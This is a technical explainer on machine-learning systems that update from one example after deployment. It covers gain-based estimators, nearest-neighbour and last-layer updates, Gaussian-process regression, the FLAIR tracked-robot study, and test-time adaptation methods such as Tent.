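# Learning from a single example at runtime: the reliability, testing and security of AI that adapts after deployment

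## What it means to learn from one example in operation

Learning from a single example at runtime means that a machine-learning system already in use changes its later behaviour after one new observation. A radio may do this when it receives an unfamiliar signal, and a robot when one of its tracks fails. Developers train, test and install most machine-learning systems, which then stay the same until someone installs a new version. For example, Karen Haigh, a consultant on embedded AI, said on the podcast From the Crows' Nest that airport weapons scanners run on a static model, which does not change without full certification. If a system learns in operation, the model in use a week after testing may differ from the one testers examined, depending on what the system encountered in between.

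In this field, a model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a program runs the function on many examples, measures the error and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Inference is the use of the trained function to make a prediction from an input, without changing the weights. Predictions are based on features, which are properties of an input that help to tell one case from another. An engineer can choose features by hand, such as the frequency of a signal or the pattern in which it repeats, or the early layers of a neural network can compute them from raw data.

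A runtime update blurs the line between training and inference. It is a change to a deployed system's weights, stored examples or memory during operation, and one line describes it:

next model = F(current model, new example)

F is the update rule, a fixed procedure that developers write before deployment. Suppose a radio predicts that a certain setting will deliver 80 out of 100 packets of data, tries it, and only 40 arrive. An update rule that closes half the gap between prediction and observation makes the next prediction 60. That fraction, here 0.5, is called the gain. A gain of 1 would make the next prediction 40, discarding all earlier experience, and a gain of 0 would leave it at 80. The learned model here is a single number, first 80 and then 60, and the learning process is the fixed rule that updates it.

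### Examples, computing time and persistence

How many examples an update needs, how long it takes to compute and how long its effect lasts are separate matters, though the word "fast" is often used for all three. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model for mathematics on one problem. Each training step used 128 copies of the problem, with eight attempted answers per copy, and rewarded the correct ones among these 1,024 attempts. The model's score on MATH500, a standard set of mathematics problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, matching the result of training on 1,209 problems. Average test scores were still rising between steps 500 and 2,000, long after the model had mastered the training problem. The training therefore used one example but about two million attempts, and the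 new weights last until someone replaces them. In *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026), training on a single mathematics problem also improved performance in physics, chemistry and biology.

Computing time also depends on engineering unrelated to data. In *Machine Learning for Embedded Systems*, Haigh, Mackay and colleagues made an existing learning library run more than 20 times faster on the processors of two radio networks.

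Four cases show how the three quantities combine. The first is the common practice of retraining a model each night on the day's records. The second comes from *Getting robots back on track by reconstituting control in unexpected situations* (Allard, Flageat and colleagues, 2026), which describes a tracked robot whose software refits a model of the robot's motion from recent sensor data. The other two come from *Rapid Learning in Machines* (Haugh, Langley and Shapiro, 2021), a report from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit in the United States. The third is the nearest-neighbour classifier, which stores every training example and gives a new item the category of the most similar stored example. The fourth is GPT-3, a language model from 2020 that could take up a new task from a few examples, such as using an unfamiliar word in a sentence. When a language model does this within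 a conversation, its weights do not change; the example is part of the text that the model reads before it answers.

| Case | New examples per update | Time to compute | How long the effect lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nightly retraining | A day's records, often thousands | Minutes to hours | Until a later retraining replaces the model |
| Robot refitting its motion model (Allard and colleagues) | A small, filtered set of recent readings | Under 225 milliseconds | Until the software detects changed conditions and resets both model and data |
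| Nearest-neighbour classifier | One | The time to write one record | Until someone deletes the record |
| Language model within one conversation | One or a few | The time to read the text | Until the conversation ends, unless other software saves it |

The robot learns quickly, but not from a single reading. An older method for damaged robots comes closer to doing so. In *Reset-free Trial-and-Error Learning for Robot Damage Recovery* (2016), the robot carries out one action for about three seconds, then uses the outcome to correct its predictions before choosing the next action. It can be useful for a robot to keep what it learns only briefly, since what it learns on a slippery ramp may be wrong on dry ground.

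A nearest-neighbour classifier learns almost instantly and forgets nothing, so a mislabelled record can cause errors for as long as it is stored. Haugh and colleagues separate the learning system, which acquires knowledge, from the performance system, which uses it. They point out that the same stored examples can serve a classifier that consults the nearest one or the nearest five, and this choice in the performance system affects how much damage a bad record does. If the classifier consults one record, a new record decides every future case that lies closer to it than to any other record. If five records vote, the other four can outvote the new one, so the system may store an example without changing any decisions.

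### Where the teaching signal comes from

A model can learn from an example only if something in the example indicates what the right output would have been. A person can provide this as a label, but labels are slow to obtain and can be wrong. Wang and colleagues used a problem about the wind pressure on a sail that was labelled with the answer 12.8, although the exact value is nearer 12.7. Before training, the model answered 12.7 in 57.8% of 128 attempts. Training on the problem still improved the model, which suggests that a label need not be exact to be useful, at least when the model already has some ability in the subject.

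Some systems use their own prediction in place of a label. Test-time adaptation, which adjusts a trained network using the unlabelled inputs it receives in use, often works this way, as does a face-recognition system that updates a stored template with each face it accepts. These systems can update without waiting for a person to provide a label. But the prediction provides no independent evidence of whether it was right, so updating on a wrong prediction may entrench the error.

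A system gains new information from outside when it observes the result of its own action. The robot compares the speed and turn it commanded with the speed and turn it measured. Haigh and Andrusenko, in *Cognitive electronic warfare*, describe the BBN Strategy Optimiser, software that learns the same way how different strategies affect a communications network under interference it has not met before. They say it performs well even when it starts with no training data, but their article gives no figures. Haigh argues that radio and radar systems in general must learn this way, because events move too fast for human supervision or for learning after the mission.

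A result is still weaker evidence than it looks because it doesn't show what a different action would have done. Haigh conceded in the podcast interview that operators can measure some effects directly but must infer others, such as radar tracking quality, and that an action may fall short because a device is faulty or because the system misread a setting. A single disappointing result is consistent with all of these explanations. Telling them apart usually requires a second observation or prior knowledge of how the equipment behaves.

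### Haigh's case for learning from one observation

The most direct argument that some systems have to learn from one example comes from radio and radar. In *Cognitive RF Systems*, a webinar for the IEEE Aerospace and Electronic Systems Society, Haigh (2026) compared radio-frequency (RF) systems with teams of robots. She argued that engineers can model the robots' world fairly well and exceptions there are rare, whereas in RF "surprise is normal, not the exception". Signals are invisible, systems must decide within milliseconds or less, and one transceiver may have more than a thousand settings to control, compared with dozens of actuators on a robot. An RF system may take in a petabyte of data a minute, but that data may contain only one example of the new signal that matters.

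Her other premise is that rare modes of operation "may be lethal before we have multiple observations". At an earlier panel in Washington, according to Shephard Media's *Fast decisions from cognitive electronic warfare technology may be crucial*, she said a new emitter (a source of transmissions, such as a radar) can be lethal in under a minute. If new signals are common and may be lethal before a second sighting, a system that needs a hundred sightings to learn them is of no use.

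Haigh argues that a system can learn from one observation if it does not start from nothing. Physical laws and well-chosen features narrow down what a new signal can be, and she calls it a myth that machine learning always needs a great deal of data. She says deep neural networks cannot learn from a single example online, so she would train the deep network before the mission, freeze its weights so that it provides fixed features, and retrain only a small part on top. Wang and colleagues' network did learn from one example, but this does not contradict her claim about online learning, because it took many hundreds of training steps and a radio has only milliseconds.

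The argument makes a stronger case for responding quickly than for learning. A system can respond to a surprise without changing its model, for instance by recognising that the signal is unknown and falling back on a cautious general plan. Haigh lists detecting new conditions and replanning as functions distinct from learning, and she advises developers to move toward full learning in small steps. Learning also cannot help if the first encounter is fatal. It is useful when the system survives a first observation and can learn from it before a second that it might not survive. Haigh gives no count in her webinar of how often this happens, so any judgement of the benefit's size rests on her thirty years in the field rather than on published measurements.

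At the Washington panel she also complained that many people rule out AI decisions in the field, and she brought up the Kalman filter, a long-accepted algorithm that revises an estimate with each new measurement. The comparison is fair in form, since a Kalman filter is an update rule F. But it adjusts only a few quantities inside a model whose structure engineers chose and analysed beforehand. It is therefore a good precedent for small updates to a well-understood model, but a much weaker one for a system that redraws the boundary between kinds of signal.

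### The objection to "one-shot learning"

Researchers often call training on one example per category "one-shot learning". Haugh and colleagues think the name is misleading because outsiders will take it to mean that a system can learn all it needs to know about a category from one case, which, they write, "will almost never occur". They give the example of the nearest-neighbour classifier, which learns something from every example it stores but reaches high accuracy after one per category only on the simplest tasks. If a category contains several well-separated subclasses, the system needs at least one example of each. Mislabelled examples and irrelevant features increase the number needed. They would prefer "one-shot training", which describes what the experimenter supplied without implying anything about the outcome.

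They propose reporting learning curves, which plot performance against the number of training examples. If a(n) is accuracy after n examples, the intercept a(0) is the starting accuracy, the slope is the rate of learning, and the asymptote is the level at which the curve flattens. A one-shot result gives only a(1). For example, one method might go from 50% to 70% after a single example and never pass 75%, while another reaches only 55% after one example but 95% after a hundred. The curves cross, so which method is better depends on how many examples the system will get before it has to act.

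The intercept shows how much the system already knew. Haugh and colleagues observe that papers on learning from few samples often leave the amount of prior experience unclear. Wang and colleagues found that nearly every problem they tried, used alone, raised the MATH500 score by about 30 points or more. A training term that encourages varied answers, with no reward for correct ones, raised it by 27.4 points. Because the improvement depended so little on the content of the example, the single problem must have mostly brought out an ability the system already had from earlier training.

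Evaluating a system in the field requires other measures besides the curve. The horizontal axis counts examples, so the curve does not show how long the system takes to learn. It also does not show whether the system still handles last week's signals after learning today's. Haigh's webinar includes computation effort and performance over time in its list of learning goals, along with data requirements and learning rate.

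Haugh and colleagues also explain why small samples are unreliable in themselves. They define the variance of a learning system as how much its error on new cases changes when the training sample changes. Variance matters most when samples are small. Physical knowledge or frozen features reduce it by fixing part of what the system would otherwise learn from the sample, but when the sample is a single example, that example alone determines the rest.

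Three questions follow from the line next model = F(current model, new example). The first is what F changes and which old behaviour shifts along with the new. F may change a single number, a stored record, the last layer of a network or all of its weights. The second is what a test before deployment can show, since it examines only the first model in a series. If any of ten examples can arrive at each step, six updates allow a million sequences, which is why Haigh wants testers to validate the learning process rather than the learned model. The third is who controls the example. A radio learns from signals that other people transmit, and some of them want it to learn the wrong thing. Haigh answered "no, we can never be sure" when asked on the podcast whether anyone can harden an algorithm enough to be certain that nobody has manipulated it.

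## Small models that update in milliseconds

The update rule F is easiest to follow when the model is a single number, such as the delivery rate that a radio expects from one of its settings. The rule that took the radio's prediction from 80 to 60 is

new estimate = old estimate + g × (observation − old estimate)

where g is the gain. It takes one subtraction, one multiplication and one addition, which an ordinary processor finishes in well under a microsecond. The hard part is choosing g. A high gain lets the system learn from one example, and it also lets one bad example mislead the system. Larger models face the same choice in less obvious places.

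### Choosing the gain

The best gain depends on how much error the old estimate and the new observation each contain. Let P be the variance of the old estimate's error, meaning its average squared distance from the truth, and let R be the variance of the measurement noise. If the two errors are independent, the error of the new estimate is (1 − g) times the old error plus g times the noise, and its variance is

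(1 − g)²P + g²R

This is smallest where its derivative with respect to g is zero, that is, where −2(1 − g)P + 2gR = 0. Solving for g gives

g = P/(P + R)

When the old estimate is as uncertain as the measurement, the gain is 0.5, as in the radio example. If P is four times R, the gain is 0.8, and if P is a ninth of R, the gain is 0.1. A Kalman filter that tracks one quantity uses the same formula.

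Suppose there is no noise and the true value jumps to 10 after a long time at 0. With a gain of 0.8, one example moves the estimate to 8. With a gain of 0.1, the first example moves it to 1, the second to 1.9, and the nth to 10 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ), so it takes sixteen examples to pass 8. A sensor that delivers a thousand examples a second supplies sixteen in 16 milliseconds, but waiting for that many is dangerous if each one is another sighting by a hostile radar.

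Now suppose the true value stays put and only noise moves the observations. Each update multiplies the old error by 1 − g and adds g times some fresh noise, so the estimate's variance V settles where V = (1 − g)²V + g²R. That gives

V = g/(2 − g) × R

With a gain of 0.8, the variance of the estimate is about 0.67 of the noise variance, and with a gain of 0.1 it is about 0.05. The fast learner's estimate is therefore typically off by about 0.82 noise standard deviations, and the slow learner's by about 0.23. Because it reacts quickly, the fast learner has this extra error from noise all the time, including the long stretches when nothing changes.

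Under the formula alone, g shrinks with each observation, because P falls to PR/(P + R). Without any allowance for change in the world, the gain is roughly 1/n at the nth observation, and after a hundred examples the system can barely learn from another. Engineers prevent this by adding an amount Q to P before each observation, to allow for how much the world may have changed since the last one. The gain then settles where Q/R = g²/(1 − g). Holding it at 0.8 requires a Q of 3.2 times R, while holding it at 0.1 requires only about a ninetieth of R. So if a system learns most of a change from one example, its designers assumed before deployment that the world changes a lot between observations.

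### What one surprising reading can establish

Suppose readings scatter around the true value with a standard deviation of 1, the estimate is 0, and a reading of 10 arrives. Ordinary noise practically never produces that. Either the true value has changed or the reading is an outlier, corrupted by something unrelated to the quantity being measured, such as a loose connector. Suppose also that at each step the true value jumps with a probability of 1 in 1,000, the sensor glitches with a probability of 1 in 100, and either event can put the reading anywhere in a range 100 units wide. A reading of 10 is then equally likely under either explanation, so the odds remain 10 to 1 in favour of a glitch, as they were before the reading arrived.

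A second reading can help tell a real jump from a glitch. After a real jump, it falls within 1 unit of the first reading about half the time. After a glitch, it falls that close only if it is also a glitch (1 chance in 100) and happens to land in the same place (about 2 in 100), a combined chance of about 1 in 5,000. A second reading that close therefore shifts the odds to about 260 to 1 in favour of a real change. This calculation assumes that glitches are independent, so it fails if a stuck sensor repeats one wrong value or an opponent sends the same false signal twice.

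The gain formula does not solve the problem, because P and R describe errors of ordinary size. With a gain of 0.8, the estimate goes to 8 whichever explanation is true. If the reading was a glitch, the next normal reading still leaves an error of 1.6. A system that must decide after the first reading can only compare the harm each mistake would do. At the odds above, it should treat the change as real if missing a real change is more than ten times as harmful as reacting to a false one. That may well be true for the lethal emitters in Haigh's argument. Designers can also cap how far one reading moves the estimate, though a cap also slows the response to real changes.

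### Storing the example

Most systems have to learn more than one number. A signal classifier, for example, assigns a category to every signal it might receive. An update from one signal therefore has to change its answers for others, and the system needs some way to determine which ones.

A nearest-neighbour classifier compares the features of a new input with those of stored examples and assigns it the category of the closest one. A version for signals can add a match radius, so that the software reports a signal as unknown if no stored example lies within that distance.

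Suppose a classifier identifies radars by the number of pulses they send per second, matching each signal to the nearest stored example within 200. Its memory holds radar A at 1,000 pulses. A signal arrives at 1,300, the classifier reports it as unknown, and an operator labels it B. The classifier now labels every signal between 1,150 and 1,500 as B. Signals between 1,150 and 1,200 would previously have been labeled A, and the label has changed although nobody has observed a signal in that range. If a third radar operates at 1,450, the classifier will label it B too.

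The match is too wide in this case because a single example of B doesn't show how much B varies, so the software uses the radius in place of that information. A radius of 20 would correctly leave the third radar unknown. But B would become unknown again as soon as it shifted its pulse rate by 2%, and the memory would fill with near-duplicates that the software must search each time. With several features, the designer must also choose their relative scales, since measuring frequency in megahertz instead of gigahertz makes it count a thousand times as much in the distance.

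Merging examples keeps the memory small. *Vegetation Health Classification for Low-Data and Edge Hardware Deployment* (2026) describes a classifier that compares the colours in a plant image with one reference histogram per class. An operator in the field adds a new image by averaging it into the reference, weighted against the images already there, and does not need to keep the image. A neural network in the paper's comparison took more than five and a half hours to train on an ordinary processor. However, if every image counts equally, each new one has less effect than the last. The fortieth image in a class moves the reference by one fortieth of the difference between them, so a bad image does little harm, but the classifier also learns almost nothing from an unusual plant.

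### Retraining only the last layer

Hand-chosen features such as pulse rate may miss distinctions that a deep network would find in the raw signal. Retraining only the network's last layer in the field takes less computation than training the whole network. The other layers stay frozen and turn each input into a list of numbers, the features φ. For each category, the last layer has one weight per feature. It multiplies each feature by its weight and adds the products to get the category's score. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1.

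When a labelled example arrives, the usual training step is

new weights for category c = old weights + η × (target − probability of c) × φ

The target is 1 for the correct category and 0 for the others, and the designer sets the step size η. Suppose there are two categories, all the weights start at zero, η is 0.5 and the example's features are (1, 2). Both probabilities start at 50%. One step changes the correct category's weights to (0.25, 0.5) and the other category's to (−0.25, −0.5). The scores for the same input become 1.25 and −1.25, and the probability of the correct category rises to 92%.

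The probabilities for other inputs change according to how well their features align with the example's. The probability for an input with features (1, 1.5) rises to 88%, while for one with features (2, −1) it stays at exactly 50%. A layer with 500 features and 20 categories has 10,000 weights, few enough for a modern processor to update in microseconds. A new category needs only one more list of weights. *The RFML Ecosystem* (2020), a review of deep learning for radio, included among its open questions how to add new signals or emitters without repeating the training process.

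The method fails when the frozen features don't capture what is new. For example, a network trained to recognise types of modulation, the way a transmitter encodes data on a radio wave, is rewarded for giving the same features to every signal with the same modulation, whichever transmitter sent it. If a new transmitter uses a familiar modulation with unfamiliar timing, its features may be nearly identical to those of an old one. Changing the last layer's weights then can't reliably separate the two, however many examples arrive, because nearly identical features produce nearly identical scores. The update will also misclassify the old transmitter's signals as belonging to the new one.

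A diagram in Haigh's slides shows a partial remedy, in which a small learner trained during the mission receives both the features the deep network extracts and traditional features chosen by engineers. If the engineers include pulse timing, the learner receives it even if the deep network doesn't extract it. The learner still misses any novelty that neither set of features captures, and the slides give no measurements of how often that happens.

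### Support vector machines and the speed of early systems

The small learner in that diagram can be a support vector machine, a classifier that draws the boundary between two categories with the widest possible margin on either side. The boundary's position depends only on the support vectors, which are the examples on or inside the margin or on the wrong side of the boundary. A new example therefore changes nothing if it falls beyond the margin on its own category's side, but otherwise it can shift the boundary noticeably.

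Sources disagree about whether a support vector machine can learn in small steps. *Generalizing, Decoding, and Optimizing Support Vector Machine Classification* (2018) describes a warm start, in which the optimiser begins from the previous solution. In an application that classifies brain signals, an online version performed about as well as the original algorithm. The drawback is that each classification takes longer as the number of support vectors grows. *Vegetation Health Classification for Low-Data and Edge Hardware Deployment* goes too far in maintaining that the common version with a curved boundary needs complete retraining for every new sample because the method compares all pairs of examples.

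Haigh and colleagues made a support vector machine library more than 20 times faster. Their radios formed mobile ad hoc networks, which connect devices without fixed infrastructure, and the learner had to select a configuration within the radio's decision loop. Existing software was too slow and used too much memory. The team measured the speed-up on 19 benchmark datasets and analysed how much each optimisation contributed.

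The study dates from March 2015, according to *Publications*, the list on Haigh's website. A table on Encyclopedia.pub includes what is probably the same system, a support vector machine for network configuration on ARMv7 and IBM PPC440 processors. The study shows that engineers could greatly speed up a learner on modest hardware without inventing a new algorithm. But a twentyfold speed-up could mean going from 100 milliseconds to 5 or from two seconds to 100 milliseconds. A radio also needs the answer by a deadline every time, which an average runtime doesn't guarantee. Xu and Mueller, in *Work-In-Progress*, therefore treat both predictability and speed as requirements for streaming data.

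### Gaussian-process regression

A robot that needs to know how fast it will turn has to predict a quantity instead of a category. Gaussian-process regression does this and attaches an uncertainty to each prediction. It treats the values of the unknown function, at any set of inputs, as draws from one joint normal distribution. The designer supplies a mean function m, which is the best guess before any data arrive, and a kernel k, which gives the covariance between the function's values at two inputs. A common choice is the radial basis function kernel,

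k = P × exp(−d²/2ℓ²)

where d is the distance between the two inputs, P is the variance of the function around its mean, and ℓ, the length scale, sets how far the influence of an example reaches.

After one observation y at the input x₁, the prediction at any other input x is

m(x) + k(x, x₁)/(P + R) × (y − m(x₁))

At x₁, the fraction equals P/(P + R), the gain from the beginning of this section. If P is four times R, the fraction is 0.8 at x₁, 0.49 one length scale away, 0.11 at two and less than 0.01 at three. The method thus applies the simple rule at every point, with a gain that shrinks with distance from x₁. The variance also changes most near the example, falling from 4R to 0.8R at x₁ and hardly at all two length scales away. The software can therefore use the variance to distinguish a prediction backed by a nearby example from one that relies on the mean function alone.

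The method uses a table of covariances between all the stored inputs. The time to solve the equations grows roughly with the cube of the number of inputs, so doubling the data makes solving them take about eight times as long. A system that must update in milliseconds therefore has to limit how many inputs it stores.

The other main problem is stale data. The kernel weights examples by how near they are to the current input, regardless of their age. Suppose the memory holds 99 readings of 0 for one command, the robot's track then breaks, and the hundredth reading is 10. With the same P and R as before, the prediction moves only to about 0.1, which is 1% of the way to the new reading, compared with 80% for the first example. Shortening the length scale does not help, since the old readings come from the same command. The designer needs a rule for when to remove them.

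### Physical knowledge in place of data

The mean function is where physical knowledge enters. A vehicle with two tracks obeys two formulas:

forward speed = (left track speed + right track speed)/2

turn rate = (right track speed − left track speed)/distance between the tracks

Suppose the driver asks for 1 metre a second straight ahead and the left track delivers half its speed. The vehicle moves at 0.75 metres a second and turns left. From its speed and rate of turn, the software can work out the fraction of its speed that each track delivers, which is 0.5 on the left and 1 on the right. It can then use those fractions to predict the result of every other command, including a sharp right turn it has not tried since the damage. Without the formulas, it could learn only about that one command and a few close neighbours from the same measurements.

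*Self-organizing Architecture of Receptron Units* (2026) applies a similar idea to drifting sensors, using a small classifier that represents each category by cluster centres. When a sensor drifts, its baseline typically shifts while the spread of its readings stays the same, so the software can move the centres it has already learned instead of retraining. If the shift is common to all categories, a few readings of one known category would be enough to correct the others. The paper's processing time of tens of microseconds is a theoretical estimate for classifying an input, based on 480 arithmetic operations, and not a measured time for an update.

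Haigh claims that hybrid models, which combine data with scientific principles and engineering expertise, outperform purely empirical ones, especially when data are scarce and conditions change. One of her charts shows estimates of how nine techniques, and using none, would perform in six environments, based on direct measurements of only some combinations. Another plots accuracy against the amount of data, with hybrid methods above deep networks, but its axes have no numbers.

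The formulas help by ruling out most possible explanations for the vehicle's motion, but they do harm if they rule out the true one. The two-track formulas can represent a weak motor or a slipping track, but they have no term for a gust that pushes the vehicle sideways. If that happens, a fitting procedure will still return two fractions, and the predictions based on them will be wrong for other commands. More data will not correct the error unless the model can also represent effects that the formulas leave out.

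### FLAIR, a robot that relearns its own motion

Allard and colleagues at Imperial College London reported the most thorough recent test of these methods on a physical machine, a tracked robot, in Nature Communications in March 2026. Their system, FLAIR (Fast Learning-based Adaptation for Immediate Recovery), sits between a human driver and the robot's existing controller. The driver commands a forward speed and a turn rate. FLAIR predicts how the damaged robot would respond to each of 10,201 possible commands, then sends the controller the one whose predicted result is closest to what the driver wanted.

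The prediction has two layers. The first is a version of the two-track formulas in which a polynomial with four coefficients lets the strength of the fault vary with the robot's situation. A constant term describes a damaged track, and a slope can describe wind whose effect depends on the robot's heading. The second layer is a Gaussian process that uses the first as its mean function and learns the effects that the formulas miss, such as slippage that occurs only at certain speeds. The driver can also read the polynomial as a diagnosis.

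Each update fits a new model to a window of recent data, at most 1,000 points, rather than to a single example. Allard and colleagues explain that with so little data, "a single noisy or incorrect data point is enough to heavily confuse the system". Much of the design is about choosing the data used to fit the model.

FLAIR first matches each command to its result, because a command takes time to show up in the robot's motion. The sensors report more often than the driver issues commands, so each command has several readings. FLAIR discards the extremes and keeps the reading closest to what the driver asked for, in effect assuming the mildest fault that fits the data. The researchers consider this the cautious choice because it leads to smaller corrections, but it also means FLAIR will tend to underestimate a fault when the readings are scattered.

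FLAIR stores its data in a grid over the range of commands, and a new point replaces the oldest point in its own cell. A robot drives forward most of the time, so if new points replaced the oldest ones regardless of cell, a long straight stretch would erase everything it had learned about sharp turns. However, FLAIR also limits the total number of points and removes the oldest overall to stay within that limit.

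Within each cell, FLAIR compares the results of similar commands and hides from the model any point that differs drastically from the rest. It keeps the hidden points because the first reading after a real fault looks exactly like an outlier. If more readings like it arrive, they become the majority and FLAIR stops hiding them, so in effect it waits for a second reading before responding to a fault.

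Waiting for new data to displace old data is slow after a sudden change, so FLAIR also has a reset. It compares how far the model predicts the robot will deviate from what the driver wants with the deviation the sensors measure. When the scaled mismatch exceeds a fixed threshold of 0.33, FLAIR clears its memory and starts again. The model adapts gradually to faults too mild to trigger a reset. The researchers report that FLAIR computes an update in 225 milliseconds, but rebuilding a useful model after a reset takes seconds because the robot has to drive to gather data.

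### How well FLAIR worked

Allard and colleagues report 740 runs, totalling about 19 hours of driving, with 20 repetitions for each method on each circuit section. An automatic driver replaced the human so that fatigue and skill would not affect the results. The main measure was tracking error, the difference between the commanded motion and the motion recorded by an external camera system. The table gives the median increase in tracking error relative to the undamaged robot. The last two columns give the share of that increase that FLAIR removed and FLAIR's median update time.

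| Circuit section | Driver alone | FLAIR | LQR | L1 | Share removed by FLAIR | Update time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winding course, constant fault | 39.6% | 7.5% | 14.2% | 7.4% | 81.1% | 122 ms |
| Winding course, changing fault | 39.3% | 17.1% | 24.6% | 30.3% | 56.6% | 123 ms |
| Slippery ramp | 29.8% | −0.3% | 15.1% | 22.4% | 101.0% | 225 ms |
| Simulated wind | 40.8% | 10.3% | 20.6% | 33.8% | 74.4% | 218 ms |
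| Ramp with obstacles | 36.8% | 16.6% | 23.1% | 25.6% | 54.9% | 225 ms |

LQR, the linear quadratic regulator, is a standard controller that computes the commands that minimize error and effort combined, given a linear model of the vehicle. L1 adaptive control compares the vehicle with a reference model and corrects for the difference. Both are strong baselines, and L1 did as well as FLAIR on the constant fault. FLAIR did better when the fault changed or depended on the robot's situation.

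The headline figure of 74.4% is the median recovery across the five sections. *New AI method helps human operators regain control of vehicles*, the university's own news article by Ntumba, reports it as "up to 74 per cent" of normal operability and says this is around twice what the existing methods recovered. Neither claim is quite right. FLAIR removed the whole increase in error on the ramp, so 74% is not the maximum. The same calculation gives median recoveries of about 49% for LQR and 25% for L1, so FLAIR recovered about one and a half times as much as LQR and three times as much as L1. FLAIR's remaining error was about half of LQR's.

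FLAIR's results under changing faults are noticeably weaker, at 56.6%. Some of this weakness is probably unavoidable, because after each change the robot drives for a while on a model of the previous fault or on very little data. The lowest figure came from the ramp with obstacles, where collisions and vibration corrupted the readings. These two sections are the closest to the conditions in which people want runtime learning, where the world changes and some of the data is wrong.

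Allard and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from a reward. The software started with no prior training and learned to correct the driver's commands while the robot drove. It never completed a run. The team stopped it as unsafe, and did not attempt the ramp, wind or obstacle sections because they could not keep it safe on flat ground. Ntumba attributes the failure largely to the limited data available while the robot was running. The result is evidence against learning from scratch on a moving vehicle, but it reveals little about reinforcement learning with extensive training beforehand.

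Two features of the tests favour FLAIR. First, the researchers produced most of the faults by scaling the speed of one track by a factor between 0 and 1, the same form that FLAIR's physical layer assumes. The slippery wood, the obstacles and an off-centre battery added unprogrammed disturbances, but this first version does not cover disturbances such as a sideways force independent of the tracks. Second, an engineer chose in advance which aspect of the robot's situation the polynomial should depend on. This was the robot's heading in every experiment except a treadmill test that imitated a ship drawn toward a canal bank, which used the robot's position. FLAIR needs no examples of a fault beforehand, but someone must correctly judge what kinds of fault are possible.

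The 225-millisecond update times on two of the sections are medians over 20 runs, so about half of those runs took that long or longer, and the median doesn't show how long the slowest took.

FLAIR had little effect on the undamaged robot, changing tracking error by between −3.1% and +5.5%, with a median of +0.7%. In a simulation of a six-legged robot with a weakened leg, it removed 138.8% of the extra error, bringing the error below the undamaged level. It cannot make the motors produce more force than they are capable of, and it fails if the sensors stop working or a disturbance such as a magnetic field makes their readings wrong. The outlier check compares readings only with each other, so it cannot detect an error that all of them share.

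## Deep networks and language models that change after one input

FLAIR fits four coefficients and at most 1,000 data points, whereas a deep network has millions or billions of weights. Haigh said in a June 2026 talk that deep networks can't learn from a single example online. Whether she is right depends on what the network has to learn. Methods developed since 2020 update an image classifier during use, without labels, to help it recognise familiar categories under new conditions such as fog. Some now work on one image at a time. Learning a new fact or category from one example requires a different kind of update, which sets the output for one input and also changes the output for similar ones.

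### Recomputing normalisation statistics

Test-time adaptation usually changes a network's normalisation layers. Each layer of an image network produces a set of channels, and each channel is a grid of numbers showing how strongly one kind of pattern appears at each place in the image. A normalisation layer rescales the values in a channel:

output = γ × (value − mean)/(standard deviation) + β

The network learns γ and β in training. Batch normalisation computes the mean and standard deviation over each batch of training images, and the network stores running averages of them for later use.

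Those averages no longer fit the data when conditions change. Suppose a channel had a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 in training, and fog lowers them to 6 and 1. A value of 7 is high for a foggy image, but with γ = 1 and β = 0, the stored averages convert it to −1.5, as if the pattern were nearly absent. Recomputing the mean and standard deviation from foggy images gives +1 instead, and requires no labels or training step.

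Recomputing the statistics works well with enough images. Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, tested it in batches of 200 images on CIFAR-10-C, a set of small photographs in ten categories with 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity. It raised accuracy by an average of 12.17 percentage points over the 75 conditions, and from 56.49% to 79.56% at the highest severity. Each of the three methods they tested also lowered accuracy in six or seven conditions. These were mostly mild changes in brightness, fog or contrast, where the original network was already at least 90% accurate and had little room to improve.

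With a single image, the batch normalisation statistics describe only one scene. A photograph that is mostly sky has few edges, so a channel that detects edges has a low mean, and the layer corrects for this as though fog had hidden the edges. Niu, Chen and colleagues (2025) identify batch normalisation as a main cause of instability for this reason in *Adapt in the Wild*. A large batch doesn't always help, because the estimates are also biased if the images have different corruptions or all show the same category. Niu and colleagues found that networks with group or layer normalisation adapt more stably. Those layers compute their statistics within each image, during training as well as at runtime, so they don't depend on the rest of the batch.

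A network with batch normalisation can instead mix its stored statistics with those of the current image. Zhang, Levine and Finn (2021), in *MEMO*, weighted the two 16/17 and 1/17, which amounts to a gain of about 0.06. In the fog example, that moves the mean from 10 to 9.76. On ImageNet-C, a corrupted version of a large photograph collection with 1,000 categories, the mixture lowered a standard error score from 76.7 to 71.4. Statistics from 256 images lowered it to 61.6, so one image gave about a third of the benefit of 256.

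### Lowering the entropy of a prediction

*Tent* (2020) introduced a method of the same name that adds a training step. Since there is no label, the step reduces the entropy of the network's own prediction:

H = −Σ p log p

The sum runs over the categories, and p is the probability the network gives to each. A 60–40 split between two categories has an entropy of 0.67, a 90–10 split has 0.33, and complete certainty has 0. After each batch, Tent changes γ and β slightly in the direction that lowers the entropy, so the network becomes more confident in the category it already rated most likely, even if that category is wrong.

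The entropy formula doesn't use the correct answer, so a network that assigns every image to the same category with complete certainty has an entropy of 0, the best possible score. Researchers call this outcome collapse. *Tent* acknowledges that optimizing a substitute objective too far can interfere with the real task, but maintains that the entropy objective needs no special limits on its updates. Later experiments with small batches contradict this claim.

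Tent is fairly safe with large batches, but its training step adds little. Guha Majumdar and Saha found that it gained 13.29 points, only 1.12 more than recomputing the statistics alone, with overlapping confidence intervals. They saw no sign of collapse over 256 consecutive batches without a reset. EATA, a method that skips uncertain or repetitive images, stayed within 0.09 points of the statistics-only method on average, which suggests that its filters left very little data to train on.

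Hwang, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *The Batch Size Can Be One*, tested the same type of network, from the same public library, on the same corruptions at the highest severity, but one image at a time. Tent scored 46.70%, compared with 81.42% in the experiment with batches of 200 and 56.49% for the network without adaptation. Hwang and colleagues kept the stored statistics for this network, so the drop of about ten points from the unadapted score comes from the entropy step. With no other images in the batch to dilute it, a confident mistake determines the whole step, and the network classifies the next image with the altered weights.

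### Averaging over altered copies of one image

Software can get more information from a single image by making altered copies, for example by rotating it or changing its colours. Every copy has the same label, so disagreement between the predictions is a sign of error, and software can detect it without outside information.

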